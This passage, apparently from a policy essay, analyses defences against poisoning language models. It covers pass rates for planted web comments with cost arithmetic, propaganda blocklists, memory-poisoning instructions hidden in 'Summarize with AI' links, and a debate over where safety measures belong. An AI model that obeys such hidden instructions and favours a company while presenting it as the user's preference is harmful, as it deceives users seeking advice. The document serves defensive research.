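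An attacker can also skip domains and post comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would end up in a model's training data. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. On their own copies of the pages, they replaced the existing comments with invented ones, so no real site was affected. Then they ran the copies through the filters that a leading open dataset uses.

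| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the tests for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

Souly and colleagues created a backdoor in their experiments with 250 poisoned documents. To get that many into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, which software can easily check first. If he posts only where comments are possible, about 4% of his comments get into the training data, so he needs to post roughly 6,300. This assumes that every site accepts his comment and that the crawler returns to the page afterwards.

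The filters did little to single out malicious comments. Pages with the invented comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The filters judge whole pages, so a malicious comment benefits from the quality of the article above it. Advertisements didn't work for attackers, because ad text isn't in the part of the page that the extraction software reads.

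Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to prefer the favoured company. After later training on clean conversations, the larger models kept less than 15% of this preference, while the smallest kept about 40%. The largest had only 1.3 billion weights, so it is uncertain how far this trend continues in larger models.

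### Collecting: one archive and many blocklists

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation whose archive supplies much of the text for most language models, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Excluding a source from the archive would keep it out of many models at once, but not all, because large developers also run their own crawlers.

Developers can also remove sources themselves. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers deleted text from domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. To their knowledge, nobody had filtered training data for Russian state propaganda in this way before.

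In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) measured how much propaganda such a list would catch. They collected 2,183 search results in nine languages on topics such as sanctions against Russia. Trained readers checked whether each page supported a particular pro-Kremlin claim and found that 388 did. A blocklist of known propaganda domains caught 137 of these, or 35%. It also flagged about 180 pages that did not support the claim.

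Neither number directly measures protection against poisoning. Most of the pages the blocklist missed were on ordinary sites, such as news and government sites. One was a commentary in the German newspaper taz, which argued that sanctions were hurting Europe. That opinion happens to match a Kremlin talking point, but a developer might have good reason to keep the page. Conversely, a flagged page may have supported some other false claim, since the readers checked each page for only one.

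Having a language model read the pages works better than checking their addresses. GPT-5.4, the most accurate language model in the test, identified 69% of the supporting pages, and 73% of the pages it flagged were in fact supporting. The smaller models often misclassified neutral articles on a topic as endorsements. Running a large model over billions of pages is expensive, so a developer might use it only for sources and subjects that are likely targets.

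Digital signatures could help developers to judge sources. With content provenance, a publisher attaches a signed record to a file, stating who made the file and how it was edited. These signatures have the same limits as sender authentication in email. A propagandist can sign his own work, and a developer can't insist on signatures until most honest publishers use them.

Signed web requests let a crawler or an AI agent prove to a website which company runs it, so the site can admit some crawlers and refuse others. The signature identifies the reader of a page, not its author, so it can't show that the text is honest. It could help a site that collects ratings tell a known company's agent from an anonymous bot. Claims about how either kind of signature affects poisoning are still based on argument rather than measurement.

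### Companies that want an assistant's recommendation

Many websites now have a button labelled "Summarize with AI". It is a link that opens an AI assistant with a request already typed in. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies had added a second instruction to the request:

1. The reader clicks the button to get a summary of the page.
2. The assistant receives a request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.
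3. If the attack works, the assistant saves this in its memory as though it were the reader's own preference.
4. Weeks later, the reader asks for advice, and the assistant favours the company.

Microsoft looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different instructions of this kind, from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including some in health and financial services and one security company. Some used a free software package advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how often an assistant followed the instructions, so its findings don't establish whether the technique works.

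Payment pressure could reach these companies because they have customers, merchant accounts and reputations to protect. Proving the case would be easier than it was for the trademark owners of 2011, who needed a test purchase to find a shop's bank. The link itself contains the instruction, which has to name the company it benefits.

However, that evidence can be faked, because anyone can write a link that tells an assistant to recommend a competitor and then report that competitor. So an investigator would have to confirm that the link appeared on the reported company's own website or in its emails.

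Advertising law is a more proportionate response than closing a merchant account. American rules already require people paid to recommend a product to disclose the payment. A reader has even less reason to suspect an advertisement when the recommendation comes from an assistant, since the assistant isn't paid and doesn't identify it as one. Regulators could treat the hidden instruction as a deceptive practice by the company that wrote it. This would do little against a seller of fake investments who expects to disappear within a month.

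The assistants' developers have the most direct control, because a small number of assistants receive nearly all such links. They can require the user's confirmation before a link changes an assistant's memory. Microsoft reports that after adding protections to its Copilot assistant, it could no longer reproduce several earlier attacks. It also lets users view and delete what Copilot has remembered. A pharmacy programme that lost its bank could look for another, but a company shut out of Copilot's memory needs a new trick to reach Copilot's users.

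### The Pravda network, which sells nothing

The Pravda network has no shop, so there is no merchant account to close. It consisted of about 150 sites in early 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites mostly copied material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. *TildeOpen LLM* cites an estimate that they published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them. The Decoder reported that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

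A business with so much output and so few readers would soon close, which is one reason to think the Pravda network's articles are meant for language models. Sanctions can make it harder for the network to pay for hosting and other expenses. But pill spammers stopped when a mailing cost more than it earned, while Pravda has no such break-even point and can continue for as long as its backers find it worth the money.

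Researchers disagree about how much the Pravda network influences chatbots. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots rarely cited Kremlin-linked sources, and referred to Pravda almost only when asked narrow questions about details that other media had not covered.

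The two results are compatible because NewsGuard asked about stories that Pravda itself had distributed, where a chatbot is most likely to find few other sources. Ridl points out that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method, whereas the academics described theirs in detail. They ran each prompt four times in two cities because chatbots' answers vary. If Alyukov and colleagues are right that the problem is a shortage of other sources, reliable publishers could reduce it by covering the false stories, without anyone having to be banned or blocked.

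Both studies concern chatbots that can search the web, whose developers can block a domain at any time. Text a model learned in training is harder to remove. To test whether a model had learned propaganda this way, DFRLab gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text.

| Source | Copies in Common Crawl | Did Llama reproduce it? |
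|---|---|---|
| An article by the Russian broadcaster RT on supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's "Reliable Russian News" | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Many pages, but those checked had no article text | No, except for some press releases |

A page's presence in the archive therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will memorise it. Meta's filters may have removed the Doppelgänger pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. Common Crawl didn't capture Glassbridge's text because the pages load it with a script, which the crawler doesn't run. Pravda couldn't be tested in this way because most of its articles appeared after Llama's training data ended in December 2023.

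DFRLab argues that only a complete and expensive retraining can fix a model that has learned such material. That is probably too pessimistic, since further training can weaken what a model has learned. But DFRLab is right that removing the text before training costs much less. Pravda's articles are fairly easy to remove because researchers publish a list of its sites. The Iranian group's articles would be harder, since they appeared on sites that also publish genuine journalism.

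### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a general case for putting defences outside the model in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is a phishing email, which might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that he should open a link. An honest colleague could send the same words. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model that refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary ones too.

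They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these defences are email filters and lists of dangerous links. They also argue that an account is easier to judge than a single request, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from the account, take time over the decision and use evidence of an attack that has already happened.

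Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for images of child sexual abuse, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think their argument applies less strongly to failures other than misuse, such as accidents or instructions hidden in a document.

Poisoning differs from misuse because the attacker corrupts the model instead of using it, but detecting it also depends on context. A malicious thumbs-up is identical to an honest one, and becomes suspicious only when it is part of a pattern, such as 100 new accounts with similar payment details praising the same false claim in the same week. The training algorithm can't use this context unless the developer gives it the account records.

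Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. There are at least three strong arguments on this side:

- **Open models have no gatekeeper.** Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, so no company can ban the user or read the requests. Whatever protection the developer trained into the model is all that remains, although users can remove much of it with further training.
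- **Models now see more of the context.** In 2024, a model typically wrote the email and a person did the rest. An AI agent may also build the fake sign-in page and collect the passwords, in which case it has the information that Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would lack.
- **Outside defences can fail too.** The distillation campaigns survived thousands of bans. When an attacker gets through, the model's own resistance limits the damage.

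Attackers can weaken the second argument by dividing the work among models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that more and more of the groups the company banned seemed to be using several models. If one model writes the email and another builds the page, each handles only a harmless part.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complained that AI companies had published too little to show how well account monitoring worked. The later reports from OpenAI and Anthropic partly fill this gap, showing that companies can find coordinated accounts and work out who is behind them, but that the same groups return.

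### Where the comparison with email breaks down

Storm's operators needed 12.4 million messages for each sale, so anything that blocked most of their mail cut their income. An attack on a model may need to succeed only once, so the important measure is how much it costs the attacker to supply enough poisoned documents or ratings.

If an attacker needs *n* documents in the training data, each attempt costs *c* and the chance that an attempt gets in is *p*, his total cost is *n* × *c* / *p*. Suppose a comment costs one cent to post. At the 4% rate from the study by Graf and colleagues, 250 documents cost $62.50. A new filter that stops 90% of the comments that now get through raises this to $625. The same improvement in filtering could ruin a pill spammer, but a government or a large company would hardly notice the extra cost and could still poison the model by posting ten times as many comments.

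A falling number of attempts is therefore weak evidence of safety, because attackers may have learned to succeed with fewer attempts rather than given up.

A model developer can be much more selective about its sources than a mail provider can. Email is an open system, and a provider that refused all messages from strangers would be useless to its customers. A model doesn't have to learn from everyone who talks to it, so its developer can ignore 99% of the available feedback, train only on feedback from accounts that are several months old, or limit how much any one source contributes on a given subject.

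The developer can also wait before training on new ratings. Cursor updates its coding model about every five hours, which leaves little time to investigate an account. A company that held ratings for a month could delete those from every account it had banned in the meantime. It could also keep older versions of the model and return to one from before an attack. Waiting slows the model's improvement, but mail providers never had this option, because a message delivered a month late is usually worthless.

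### Who else pays for the controls

Identity checks would make accounts more expensive for attackers, but they would also link people's names to what they ask. Users discuss illnesses, debts and political opinions with chatbots, and a company that stores their identity documents can lose them in a data breach or be forced to give them to a government. Blocking whole countries also affects ordinary users. Russian operatives used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on Russia, and ordinary Russians who want to use ChatGPT have to do the same.

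After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that the resellers had exploited most. This affects fewer people than verifying everyone, but students and small companies are among those hurt most by delays.

Secret countermeasures are harder to contest than a ban, because customers can't appeal a decision they don't know about. The US agencies recommend that AI companies quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, since an open refusal would prompt the distiller to switch accounts. SecureWorld notes that a legitimate customer with heavy usage might now wonder whether this is happening to them.

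Controls on sources affect small publishers most. In the search results that Tonneau and colleagues studied, 25% of blog pages supported the pro-Kremlin claim, compared with 3% of Wikipedia pages. A developer who dropped all blogs would lose three harmless pages for each one that supported the claim. Removing all comment sections would stop the attack that Graf and colleagues describe, but it would also remove the corrections and first-hand experience that readers post. In a language with few large publishers, such rules could remove much of the available text.

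Developers could avoid some of the loss of privacy by letting anyone talk to the model anonymously and counting only verified volunteers' ratings in training. However, the ratings would then reflect only the preferences of people willing to identify themselves. Each subject would also have fewer honest raters, so a handful of dishonest volunteers could outvote them more easily.
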